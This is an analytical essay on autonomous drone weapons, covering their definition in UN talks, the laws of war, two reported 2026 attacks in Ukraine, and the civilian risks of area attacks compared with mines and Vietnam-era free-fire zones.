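# Autonomous drones that kill soldiers: area attack, target selection and trust in the selection

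## What autonomous weapons are and the rules they fall under

Autonomous weapons find and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Armies have used some of them for decades, mostly to shoot down missiles. Cheap drones with cameras and on-board computers can now use the same approach to kill soldiers, and reports of a test near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, have made this a practical issue. These drones can attack in two broad ways. In an area attack, people choose a place and a time, and the drone strikes whatever it finds there. In a selective attack, the users intend the drone to strike only some of what it finds, such as tanks or enemy soldiers.

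In any single attack, a drone that selects its targets and spares some people does less harm than one that kills everyone in the area. But a commander who knows that a drone will kill everyone has a strong reason to keep it away from villages, and that reason is weaker if the commander trusts the drone to tell soldiers from farmers. If that trust leads commanders to send many more drones over many more people, the selective drones could kill more civilians in total. Whether they would depends on both the machines and the people who send them.

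### The definition

Since 2014 states have argued about what counts as an autonomous weapon, mainly in Geneva under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Their Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) keeps a working draft. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), provisionally defines these systems as a combination of weapons and technical parts that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator stepping in to carry out any of those tasks. Engaging a target means using force against it. The group added that a weapon still counts if a person set the parameters of its targets beforehand, or if it only injures people or destroys objects, despite the word "lethal" in the name.

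In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) describes the usual understanding that autonomous weapons do not create their own sets of targets, but look for what people tell them to. A definition that excluded weapons with human-set parameters would therefore exclude almost all of them.

The word "identify" has been more contentious. The group's chair dropped it in May 2025, reasoning that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and restored it in December. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, he added the point about parameters to calm fears that restoring the word would narrow the definition. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) welcomed the addition but still raised that concern. The concern seems reasonable, because Sari finds at least five meanings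 of "identify" in the group's debates. They range from detecting that something is there, which a simple sensor can do, to judging that it is a lawful target, which almost no existing machine does.

A June 2026 version of the definition excluded any system for which the people behind the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". Sari takes this exclusion to cover targets that people have found and checked before launch, so on his reading an army could not escape the definition by calling everyone in a certain wood a "group of targets". The group's final report, adopted in September, still contains a definition, though Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the whole text as significantly watered down. In November, states agreed to further talks and left open whether any rules would bind them, according to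 CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

How such a weapon works is less contested. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war and helps victims of war, describes the mechanism in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure heat, movement, shape, sound or radio signals. Software or simple circuitry compares the readings with a target profile, the pattern of sensor data that the weapon treats as a target, and a match triggers the strike. This process does not require artificial intelligence. Because the strike depends on what the sensors detect, the user cannot know in advance exactly who or what the weapon will hit, or when.

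By this standard, autonomous weapons have existed since at least 1980, when the Phalanx gun, which defends warships, entered service. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, lists Phalanx along with the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems and Harpy-type munitions, which seek out and attack radars. The ICRC finds that armies still use most such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and nearly always with an operator watching. A drone that finds and attacks soldiers on its own differs from these uses in most respects.

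### Flying, following and picking

News reports use "autonomous" for very different abilities. A drone may fly itself, holding its height and following a route with no pilot at the controls. It may also follow a target that a person has picked. In that case, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and software steers the drone into it. The ICRC leaves both abilities outside its definition, because neither navigation nor locking on to a pre-defined target takes the choice of target away from a person. A drone does take over that choice when it selects a particular vehicle or soldier that no person has chosen.

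Scholars also blur the line between a drone that selects its target and one that follows a target a person selected. The law professor Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, gives Russia's Lancet drone as an example of an autonomous weapon in use in Ukraine, and describes it as circling an area before striking a preselected target. If a person preselected the target, the Lancet did not select it. Heller notes that a human normally supervises Lancet missions and that it is unclear whether any ran fully autonomously. Most such accounts can be classified by whether a person had chosen the particular victim before the drone committed to the strike.

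Military writers describe the human role in relation to a "loop", the cycle of finding, choosing and striking a target. With a human in the loop, the weapon strikes only targets that a person has selected or approved. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and strikes targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can stop the weapon once it is active.

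American policy is similar. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* says that the Pentagon classifies weapons mainly by the operator's role, and much less by how advanced the technology is. Pentagon policy also counts a supervised weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets with no further input. That seems right, since a person has less control over a strike that proceeds unless they veto it than over one they must approve. Some states have objected in Geneva that a weapon could fall outside the definition even if a human approves its proposals without real scrutiny.

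Jamming pushes armies along this scale. A remotely piloted drone needs a radio link to carry video to the pilot and commands back. A jammer blocks the link with noise, and the drone crashes or misses. Software that finishes the attack on board needs no link, so it becomes more useful as jamming improves. Often the software only needs to follow a target. The pilot picks the target from a distance, while the link still works, and the drone covers the last stretch alone. Letting the software pick targets becomes attractive when jamming cuts the link before anyone can see a target, or when an army has more drones than pilots. But jamming also prevents human supervision, because nobody can call off a drone once the link is cut.

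### The rules of war

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to other weapons. Its duties fall on states and people, not on machines, as the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) wrote in its December draft.

Under the basic rule of distinction, attackers must tell civilians and civilian objects from combatants and military objectives, and may aim only at the latter. Some objects, such as tanks and warships, are military by nature. Others become targets only through their use, and can later stop being targets. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and returns to ordinary service before the strike. The law also forbids "indiscriminate" attacks, but the term has a technical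 meaning and does not automatically cover every attack that kills everyone in a place.

Even when the target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage the attacker anticipates. The deaths of enemy soldiers who are still fighting do not count in that comparison.

Precautions in attack are the steps an attacker must take to respect the other rules. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military objectives. This is difficult when the planner does not know which object the weapon will strike. The ICRC says commanders must judge in advance every strike the weapon could make, over the whole area and the whole time it is active. Sari thinks this is not enough to fulfil the duty, because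 knowing that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets does not show that the object in front of the sensor is a launcher and not a lorry. If the whole check has to happen before launch, the safest course is to keep the area small and the time short. The machine's ability to recognise objects becomes part of the precaution if some of the checking is left until the strike.

The law also protects soldiers who are *hors de combat* ("out of the fight") because they are surrendering, have been captured, or are too wounded or sick to fight. A related rule forbids denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon aimed at people would not carry a significant risk of breaking these rules. The rules apply to a drone that kills everyone on a battlefield even if no civilians are nearby,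 because a soldier can be wounded or surrender at any moment.

### From everything to some things

Area attack and selective attack are the ends of a range. Even a drone with orders to attack everything needs software to separate an object from mud, branches and shadow in the camera image before it can strike. "Everything" therefore means everything that fits a very wide target profile, perhaps anything warm or anything that moves. Narrowing the profile to vehicles, then to tracked vehicles, then to one army's tanks turns an area attack into a selective one, with no obvious border between the two.

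Sources disagree on whether mines are autonomous weapons. The ICRC classes them as unsophisticated autonomous weapons because a sensor triggers them and no person picks the victim. Sari excludes them because a mine reacts to whatever disturbs it and applies no criteria to discriminate between victims. An area-attack drone doesn't fit neatly into either view. Unlike a mine, it searches for victims, but it may be hardly better at discriminating between them.

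What people decide before launch and what they leave to the machine varies a good deal across the range of autonomous weapons. Sari explains the division by starting with how NATO chooses targets when it has time. Political authorities approve kinds of target. Analysts build a file on each candidate, others test the intelligence, and a review checks that the target is lawful. A commander approves a list. Just before firing, the crew confirms that the object in view is the one on the list. This process gradually narrows the choice of target, and an autonomous weapon usually takes over only the last part of it.

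The Harpy, an Israeli munition, takes over a small part of the targeting decision. It circles in an area set by its users, compares each radar signal it detects with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, and dives on a match. If the radar falls silent, it breaks off. Nobody needs to know beforehand where the radars are. People have already decided that hostile radars are lawful targets, which signals count as hostile and how close a match must be, so the machine only selects which radar to attack. Sari argues that it has little room to mistake another kind of object for a target, because the signal it tracks is the feature that puts an object in the target category.

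He contrasts this with a looser configuration modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided weapon that recognises targets by image. In its standard use, the crew assigns a target to each weapon. Sari supposes instead that users send such a weapon to search an area for mobile air defences and self-propelled guns at unknown positions. It would have to sort the objects it detects into types, rank the candidates, divide its attack among them and track each one until impact. People would still set the categories, but the machine would rely on learned visual features that are only proxies for the legally relevant facts. The lawfulness of a strike would depend on how well those features match the facts.

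Sari considers it unrealistic for now to expect a weapon in the field to carry out the whole targeting process, from discovering unknown enemies to judging them lawful targets. The usual counterexample is the reported use in Libya in 2020 of Turkish Kargu-2 drones, to which a UN panel attributed a "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari points out that even if the panel was right, its account does not establish that the drones carried out the earlier stages of the process on board.

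So a narrower target profile does not always leave more of the choice to the machine. The Harpy is very selective but leaves little of the choice to the machine. A drone that hunts enemy soldiers while sparing civilians and the wounded would also be selective, but the machine would have to make much of the choice itself. In an area attack, the machine makes little of the choice because people have already treated the whole place as a target. If they are wrong about who is there, the drone will not correct the mistake.

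Heller argues that autonomous weapons do not "decide" anything. When one kills, the decision belongs to the humans who determined which kinds of people and objects it would attack. The ICRC stresses that those humans cannot know whom it will strike. Both are right, because people choose the kind of target and the machine selects the individual one. This matters little for an incoming missile, since knowing the kind of target is almost enough to justify attacking it. For a person, it matters more, because whether an attack is lawful depends on whether that person is fighting or surrendering at that moment, which no one can determine before launch.

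In an area attack, only the choice of place and time protects civilians and wounded soldiers. A selective weapon adds a software filter, and a commander who trusts the filter may send the weapon to a larger or busier area.

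## Two reported attacks: soldiers near Bakhmut and civilians in Zaporizhzhia

In the summer of 2026, journalists reported on two attacks that fall near opposite ends of this range. In 2024, Ukrainian drones near Bakhmut reportedly attacked whatever they found on a stretch of the front line. In July 2026, a Russian drone flew into the city of Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, apparently to hit propane tanks, and killed three civilians. There is far more physical evidence for the second attack.

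### The test near Bakhmut

The account of the Bakhmut test comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who spoke to New Scientist at a Ukrainian embassy press event, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). The magazine published its article on 10 June 2026. Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), a short notice of the article, describes the drones as set to destroy anything in a given area.

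The test took place near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, a contested town just to the west, and used ten quadcopters (small drones with four rotors). According to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*, their users programmed them to fly 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes. The drones then switched to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets and attacked them. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said. The drones sent back no video and had no other link to their users, so nobody could watch the attack or call it off.

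This is almost purely an area attack. The AI model must have had some target profile, but nothing in Kokhanovskyy's description suggests that it could rule anyone out as a target.

Afterwards, piloted drones flew over the area and found two dead soldiers and a destroyed truck. Niles writes in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* that Kokhanovskyy's company sent these drones. *No operator and no communication*, from the Ukrainian news site Головне в Україні, attributes the trial to an unnamed military unit and reports that Kokhanovskyy was not there, so at least part of his account is probably second-hand.

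The piloted drones found two dead soldiers and a wrecked truck. If each of the ten autonomous drones could strike once, three of them could have done all this damage. The other seven may have hit the same targets, crashed, found nothing, or struck something that nobody noticed. It isn't certain that the autonomous drones killed the two soldiers. Both armies were fighting over the area with other weapons, and unless someone had filmed the same ground shortly before the test, the soldiers could already have been dead and the truck already wrecked.

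The more serious gap for the law is the lack of information about what the soldiers were doing when the drones found them. One of them may have been wounded or trying to surrender. Soldiers in this war do surrender in places where they can see only drones. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, opens with a captured Russian who recalled seeing no Ukrainian soldier until he gave himself up. A pilot with a video feed might notice raised hands. The drones near Bakhmut had no pilot or feed, so there is no video of what each one detected before it struck. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that such attacks may leave no operator logs either, which makes violations harder to verify and easier to deny.

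Everything public about the test comes from this one interview, and no later account adds a second witness. Other outlets soon repeated the story, some with more certainty than the original. *Line Crossed?* (2026), published in Small Wars Journal two days later, said the drone maker had "confirmed" the killings. By November, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) was describing a swarm that had "slammed into a field" and killed at least two combatants, in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*.

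Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest. He makes drones, wants Ukraine to relax its rules on autonomy, and is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a person only at the last step. But if he wanted to advertise his product, he would probably have claimed more than two soldiers and a truck from ten drones, and would not have volunteered that he missed the test. Something close to what he describes probably took place, but the details are much less certain.

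### What Ukraine allowed

Ukraine has not officially confirmed the test, and according to Niles, its military officials did not answer New Scientist's questions about it. Other officials said at a news conference that AI helps identify targets but humans make the final decision. That matches the rule dev.ua describes, which forbids using AI in the final stage of an attack on enemy personnel.

It is unclear whether this rule already applied in 2024. If it did, the unit broke it, and Kyiv would have a good reason to stay silent. Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that the test was never repeated, and he blames the restrictions for the project's lack of progress. One academic the magazine consulted concluded instead that the test must have shown humans in the loop to be more effective. The modest results fit that explanation, but the ban is enough to explain why nobody repeated the test.

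Ukraine may loosen the ban. Tom's Hardware reports that the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that Ukrainian forces are testing AI systems that select targets independently in Russian-occupied Crimea. If the ban covers only attacks on people, tests against equipment would not break it, although military equipment often has people in it.

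### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On 3 July 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert who advises Ukraine's defence minister, warned that Russia had begun to use an autonomous version of its Molniya drone in large numbers in Zaporizhzhia. The Molniya looks like a small model aeroplane. Beskrestnov had earlier described one that carried a camera and a computer but no control antenna. *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (Levytska, 2026) quotes him: "A UAV detector no longer saves you." These detectors pick up radio signals between a drone and its pilot, so they cannot detect a drone that flies without a pilot.

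Three days later, a drone struck a petrol station in the city. By that evening, officials had counted two dead and nine injured, according to the same-day Ukrainian report *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі* (Шподарева, 2026). The death toll later rose to three: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

The claim that a Russian drone had chosen its own target in Zaporizhzhia reached a wide audience on 24 August, when The New York Times published the findings of Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage. *NYT* (2026), a summary by the independent Russian news outlet Meduza, describes how they think the drone worked. Before launch, an operator programmed it to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station. On the way, it compared its camera view with stored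 images of the terrain to stay on course without a pilot. As it got close, it searched the scene for the kind of object its developers had trained it to recognise, in this case propane tanks, and picked one to hit.

Some of the investigators' reasons for thinking so are much stronger than others. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The drones they examined had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. This is good evidence that no pilot was steering by radio. But it doesn't show that the drone selected a target, because a weapon can fly to fixed coordinates without a pilot, as cruise missiles have done for decades.

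The computer is even weaker evidence. Investigators found the Nvidia Jetson Orin inside the drones, a small computer for robots and machine vision that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was genuine, according to The Insider, another independent Russian outlet. But Russia also puts this computer into weapons that can take orders from people. Litnarovych (2025) reported in *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI‑Powered Shahed‑136 Drone* that Beskrestnov published photographs in June 2025 of a Shahed attack drone with the same computer and a direct radio link to Russia. The computer therefore shows only that it was possible for the drones to select targets.

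The most persuasive evidence is the software. The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could read its code, and they said it showed which kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise and attack. Unlike a missing antenna, this bears directly on target selection. However, the public has only the experts' word for it, and Ukraine is a party to the war. Ukrainian officials showed the newspaper's reporters the wreckage of two drones of the same type, but the article contains no picture of the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. Still, the separate pieces of evidence are consistent with one another, and autonomous selection is the most likely explanation.

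Whether this makes the drone an autonomous weapon depends on what counts as its target. If the target was the petrol station, people had selected it and the software only guided the drone there. But nobody had marked a particular tank, so if the target was a single tank, the drone was meant to select it. Russia could argue that the tanks at one named station are a "group of targets" that people had determined, which would have put the drone outside the June 2026 definition. One could reply that the operators had probably never looked at the tanks and had only told the drone what tanks look like.

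### How the drone missed

The accounts of the drone's last few seconds differ in wording but describe the same event. The Insider reports that the drone failed to manoeuvre around a building near the station and exploded close by. Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* reports that it crashed into a wall before it reached the tanks. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that it failed to clear a building and exploded near civilians who were sheltering. On the day of the attack, the head of the regional administration said that the drone hit the grounds of the station and damaged cars there. His statement is less precise, but it is compatible with a crash into a building at the edge of the site.

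The drone failed in flight, hitting a building on its way to the propane tanks. It did not mistake the three people for tanks, so a better image recognition model would not have saved anyone. Better flying might have made things worse, because the drone would then have reached full propane tanks at a station with people around it.

Most of the danger came from the planners' decision to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city on a Monday morning. A petrol station is normally a civilian object, and becomes a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it brings a definite military advantage. None of the accounts mentions any military use of this one. Even if it had a military use, the attackers would still have had to weigh the likely harm to drivers and staff against the military advantage. The drone could not do this for them, because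 a target profile for propane tanks contains nothing about people nearby. Responsibility is also complicated because, as Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes, the operators selected a category of target and not a victim.

### Claims to be first

New Scientist presented the Bakhmut test as the first time that fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe the Zaporizhzhia strike caused the first deaths inflicted by Russia without a human in the loop. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS described the strike more narrowly as the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system killed civilians. These claims could all be true, since they concern different armies and different victims.

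The best known of the older candidates is the reported use of the Kargu-2 in Libya in 2020. The UN panel that reported it did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2 that had selected its own target, and a pilot may have been controlling the drone that day even though it can work without a link. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for either of the 2026 reports. In the Bakhmut case, a person close to the project at least says that the autonomous mode was on and that soldiers died.

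In 2023, reports described Ukrainian drones finding and attacking targets without human help. According to dev.ua, those drones attacked vehicles and not infantry, so the Bakhmut test could still count as a first. But a drone that destroys a truck usually kills the driver too, so if the 2023 reports are accurate, autonomous drones may well have killed soldiers a year before the test. The new element near Bakhmut would then be that the drones targeted people directly.

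A Ukrainian general, Vladyslav Klochkov, called the MS001, a version of the Shahed, a "digital predator" that strikes without external commands, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. The radio link in the Shahed from June 2025 is a reason to be cautious about this claim. If a drone has both a vision module and a link to an operator, the wreckage alone isn't enough to tell whether the module or the operator chose the target.

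In 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* judged that drones with machine vision could not yet tell targets apart independently and still relied on human intelligence. CSIS, also in 2025, described fully autonomous warfare as an aspiration in Ukraine, with human oversight still critical in decisions to attack. These assessments are evidence against the more ambitious claims about drones that assess their targets, but only weak evidence against the reported Bakhmut test, because a drone that attacks everything has little need to tell one target from another.

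Which attack counts as the first also depends on the definition of an autonomous weapon. If mines qualify, as the Red Cross holds, autonomous weapons have been killing soldiers for well over a century. A claim to be the first therefore needs qualifications, such as that the weapon was a drone, that it used an AI model, and that it killed a person whom nobody had selected. Even then, the actual first attack may have gone unrecorded, because the side that launched the drones may have had no video of it and the other side no survivors.

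### A front line and a city

The drone in Zaporizhzhia had a much narrower target profile than the drones near Bakhmut, which barely discriminated between targets. Yet it killed three civilians, while nobody has reported that the drones near Bakhmut killed any. Where the drones flew explains most of this difference. A drone that targets propane tanks would probably have found nothing to attack on the front line near Bakhmut, and a drone in "Terminator mode" over the petrol station could have attacked anyone who had stopped for fuel.

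People worry about roughly this pattern with selective weapons. Even at the front line, using the drones risked killing civilians, because they could not have recognised a resident who had stayed behind near Chasiv Yar.

But the cases don't fit the argument very well. It concerns commanders who send a weapon among civilians because they trust it to spare them, and nothing suggests that the Russian operators had any such trust. They appear to have used target recognition to increase the damage, by finding the most explosive thing at the station. Russia had also been attacking Ukrainian cities for years with weapons that could not tell soldiers from civilians. A drone that jammers cannot cut off and radio detectors cannot pick up would have been attractive for these attacks however well it selected targets.

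Another difference is that the Ukrainian unit was fighting in its own country, where any civilians in the area would have been its own people, while the Russian operators were attacking a city held by the enemy. This alone could explain why only the Ukrainian unit kept to the front line, even if both sides had used the same drone.

The two attacks therefore illustrate the argument but do not prove it. A fair test would check whether a single army, in the same war and against similar targets, sent the more selective kind of weapon closer to civilians than the less selective kind.

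## Attacking everything in an area

Before an area attack, people have to conclude that a piece of ground holds enemy forces and nobody else. They may base this on surveillance flights, intercepted radio traffic, and reports from prisoners and forward troops. They then draw the area's borders on a map, load the coordinates into the weapon, and set when it may start attacking and when it must stop. After launch, the weapon flies to the area and strikes whatever fits its very wide target profile.

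Soldiers are distinguished from civilians only in that first conclusion, and better sensors can't correct a mistake in it. The borders and the time limit only keep the attack close to the place and the moment that people examined.

### Barrages, mines and drones

Armies attacked areas long before they had drones, mainly with artillery barrages and landmines.

| Weapon | What triggers the strike | How long the danger lasts | Whether anyone can call it off |
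|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery barrage | A gunner fires at a place | Minutes, apart from shells that fail to explode | Yes, except for shells already in the air |
| Anti-personnel mine | The victim steps on it or pulls a wire | Years or decades, unless the mine has a timer that disarms it | No, someone has to find and remove it |
| Area-attack drone | Software finds something that fits the target profile | Until the time window closes or the battery runs out | Only over a working radio link |

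An artillery gunner aims at a place, and the shells kill people who happen to be there. Many shells hit nobody, someone in a cellar has a fair chance of surviving, and an observer who spots a family on the road can radio the guns to stop. A mine stays where it is, so a lucky person can cross a minefield unharmed. An autonomous drone searches for people, so while it is in the air it may be more dangerous than shells or mines to a civilian caught in the open.

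The danger from a small quadcopter usually ends within an hour, though, because its battery runs out. A drone that crashes without exploding still leaves a live warhead on the ground, and one that could land and wait with its motors off would be much more like a mine. The drones near Bakhmut had no radio link, so their users had no more control over them after launch than they would have over a buried mine.

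### Ten minutes and a year

The risk to civilians depends heavily on how long the attack lasts. Suppose that a civilian enters the area once every 50 hours on average. The chance that anyone enters during a ten-minute attack is roughly one in 300. If a mine stays active there for a year, the expected number of entries is about 175.

Not all of those 175 people will step on the mine, and it can explode only once. If each of them has a one in a hundred chance of stepping on it, the mine has about an 83% chance of injuring or killing someone during the year. Even if the drone finds and kills everyone who enters during its ten minutes, its chance of killing a new arrival is only about 0.3%, roughly 250 times lower than the mine's.

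This favours the drone, but the figure covers a single attack. An army that makes 300 such attacks over similar ground should expect a civilian to walk into one of them.

The calculation also leaves out civilians who are already inside when the window opens. If each visitor stays for five hours, the area holds 0.1 civilians on average at any moment, thirty times the number expected to arrive during the attack. Shortening the window doesn't protect these people or residents who never left. Only a good look at the area beforehand can protect them, and that information quickly goes out of date. If the last surveillance flight ended three hours before the window closes, the expected number of unseen arrivals is 0.06, eighteen times the figure for the window alone. The expected number of unseen arrivals therefore depends on the time between the last reliable check and the last possible strike.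 For drones like those near Bakhmut, that time includes a flight of about ten minutes before the search begins.

The rate at which civilians enter an area varies. Farmers go out at dawn, and shelling in one village may send its residents down the road into the next. An average arrival rate from a quiet month could badly understate the risk to civilians during a battle.

### What counts as an indiscriminate attack

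Killing everyone in an area sounds indiscriminate, but the legal test is narrower. Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I, the text of which appears in Crimes of War's *Art 51*, lists three kinds of indiscriminate attack:

- attacks that the attacker does not direct at a specific military objective
- attacks with a weapon or tactic that nobody can direct at a specific military objective
- attacks with a weapon or tactic whose effects nobody can limit as the Protocol requires

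In each case, the attack counts as indiscriminate only if, as a result, it is "of a nature to strike military objectives and civilians or civilian objects without distinction." France voted against Article 51 at the conference that adopted it, but the ICRC now considers this definition part of customary law, both in civil wars and in wars between states. Customary law binds states whether or not they joined the Protocol.

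Suppose an enemy infantry company holds a wood whose last residents left months ago, and an army sends ten drones to kill everyone there. According to the ICRC, attackers may directly target enemy combatants, and the army has directed the attack at them. The borders and the time limit confine the attack's effects. The wood contains no civilians whom the drones could mistake for soldiers. The attack could therefore kill every soldier in the wood without being indiscriminate, even though the attackers never knew where each one was. It could still break other rules, such as the one protecting the wounded.

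If the army does not know who is in the wood and launches the drones anyway, it has not directed the attack at a specific military objective. Several states hold that a piece of land can itself be a military objective, such as a pass the enemy must use, but that would not make the people on it lawful targets.

The case is harder if the attackers know that a family still lives at the edge of the wood. If they used artillery, they would normally treat the family's possible deaths as incidental harm and weigh them against the military advantage. But a drone that attacks everyone it finds would fly at the family themselves. Because the attackers know that the family fits the target profile, the harm is hard to call incidental, and the case looks closer to a direct attack on civilians.

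Article 51(5) gives two examples of indiscriminate attacks. One is an attack that breaks the rule of proportionality. The other is a bombardment that treats several "clearly separated and distinct" military objectives as a single objective when they are in a city, town, village or other area with a similar concentration of civilians.

Suppose a town contains three lawful targets: an ammunition store in the north, a headquarters by the railway station and a repair yard in the south. If an army draws one border around the town and releases drones to attack everything inside, it makes an indiscriminate attack, because it treats the streets and homes between the targets as part of them. Arguing that the drones strike objects one at a time would be a weak defence, since they would strike the homes that way too. To use the drones lawfully, the army would need at least a separate, tight border around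 each site and good reason to think that no civilians were inside.

### How the judgement fails

The simplest failure is a mistake about who is in the area. In Vietnam, the United States declared some areas "free-fire zones", where its forces could fire much more freely. Simons, a journalist who covered the war, recalls in *Free Fire Zones* that American troops seldom knew for certain which villages supported the Viet Cong guerrillas, who often wore the same black cotton clothes as most peasants. Investigators frequently found after an attack that the village had been peaceful. The people who choose an area for drones to attack must still be able to recognise guerrillas, even though the drones don't need to.

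Civilians may also stay after a warning, or come back too early. Some Vietnamese villagers could not read the leaflets that told them to leave, and hurried evacuations left many others behind. Villagers could stay near their land and risk their lives in a free-fire zone, join the Viet Cong, or become refugees in government territory, according to Charlie Company's *Free-Fire Zone* (2013), a page about the war. In Syria, many civilians went home after the Assad government fell at the end of 2024. Casualties from mines and leftover explosives there rose by more than half in 2025, to 1,602, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). A drone attack that ends in minutes avoids most of the danger to people who return months later, but it still endangers someone who slips back that morning to feed animals.

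The attacker's own soldiers are also at risk. Front lines move, patrols get lost, and a target profile broad enough to match any enemy soldier will usually match a friendly one.

Even if the judgement about an area is correct, a navigation error can make the drone search the wrong ground. A drone that has lost satellite navigation to jamming and flies five kilometres with a heading error of two degrees ends up about 175 metres to one side of its intended path. If a village begins 100 metres beyond the border, the drone could be searching the village while its software places it in the wood. Planners can leave a wide margin around the area, but the margin has to cover the drone's worst likely error, and jamming makes that error harder to predict.

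Even with no civilians nearby and perfect navigation, the weapon cannot accept a surrender. Neither can a shell or a mine, but a drone targets the soldier individually, and he has no way to stop it. The legal difference comes from Article 41 of the same Protocol, which protects anyone whom an attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as *hors de combat*. A gunner ten kilometres away usually cannot see raised hands. The drone's camera may have them in full view just before impact, but nobody is watching and the software has no category for them. Lawyers could argue about whether the attackers should have recognised the surrender, given that they chose to send a camera that nobody was monitoring.

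Wounded soldiers face a related danger when drones arrive in a group. If the first drone injures a soldier, the next may attack him as he lies on the ground, even if the area was chosen carefully, because he still fits the target profile.

### Restraint through crudeness

These failures are fairly easy to foresee, which is a kind of safeguard. A commander who releases a weapon that attacks everything can't expect it to spare bystanders, and he can't easily blame the software afterwards. Before using it near a village, he has to show that the villagers have left or accept that he is about to kill them. The risk to his own troops also gives even a callous commander a reason to keep the area small and well away from anyone he wants alive.

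But this restraint only works on a commander who believes there are bystanders and cares about them. In Vietnam, American commanders could assume there were no bystanders in a free-fire zone and treat everyone there as an enemy.

Officially, the zones governed permission to use artillery and air strikes. The American command created them in 1965 and later renamed them "specified strike zones". Province chiefs had to approve the firing and routinely did. An official inquiry into the My Lai massacre of 1968, in which American soldiers killed as many as 400 civilians, cited a directive that strike zones should exclude populated areas. For *My Lai probe hid policy that led to massacre*, the historian Porter obtained the full text and found that the sentence continued "except those in accepted VC bases." These bases included large areas under long-term Communist rule, where many civilians lived.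 General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in Vietnam, wrote in his memoirs that "anybody who remained had to be considered an enemy combatant."

Porter is making a case against the army, but the directive and the memoir are the army's own words and are hard to read any other way. Simons explains that the reasoning was unlawful because civilians who stay after a warning to leave are still protected, and an attacker cannot shift its duty to discriminate onto them by declaring an area free of civilians.

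The Pentagon tried to tighten the rules. Soldiers carried wallet-sized cards with instructions to use firepower with care, and later versions allowed a free-fire zone only after civilians had been removed. Soldiers often ignored the rules, and Simons cites a military lawyer, Major Mark Martens, who judged them "radically ineffective".

The most troubling cases involved troops on foot. Porter recounts an investigation by two American journalists, who found that a unit called Tiger Force had carried out at least 19 killing sprees against civilians in strike zones. The soldiers could see their victims and tell a farmer from an armed man. Their commanders told army investigators that the free-fire zone had justified the killings. The label on the map had given soldiers a reason to stop checking, as people fear trusted software will. An area attack can therefore create false confidence, as a selective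 weapon can, if people trust the zone's borders as much as others might trust a machine.

Landmines provide an even longer record of whether armies hold back from using a weapon because it is crude. Armies have used mines for more than a century, although everybody knows that a mine can't tell a soldier from a child. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020.

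About 84% of them were civilians, according to ABC News. In Myanmar, where both the army and its opponents lay mines widely, almost two-thirds of townships now have some contamination.

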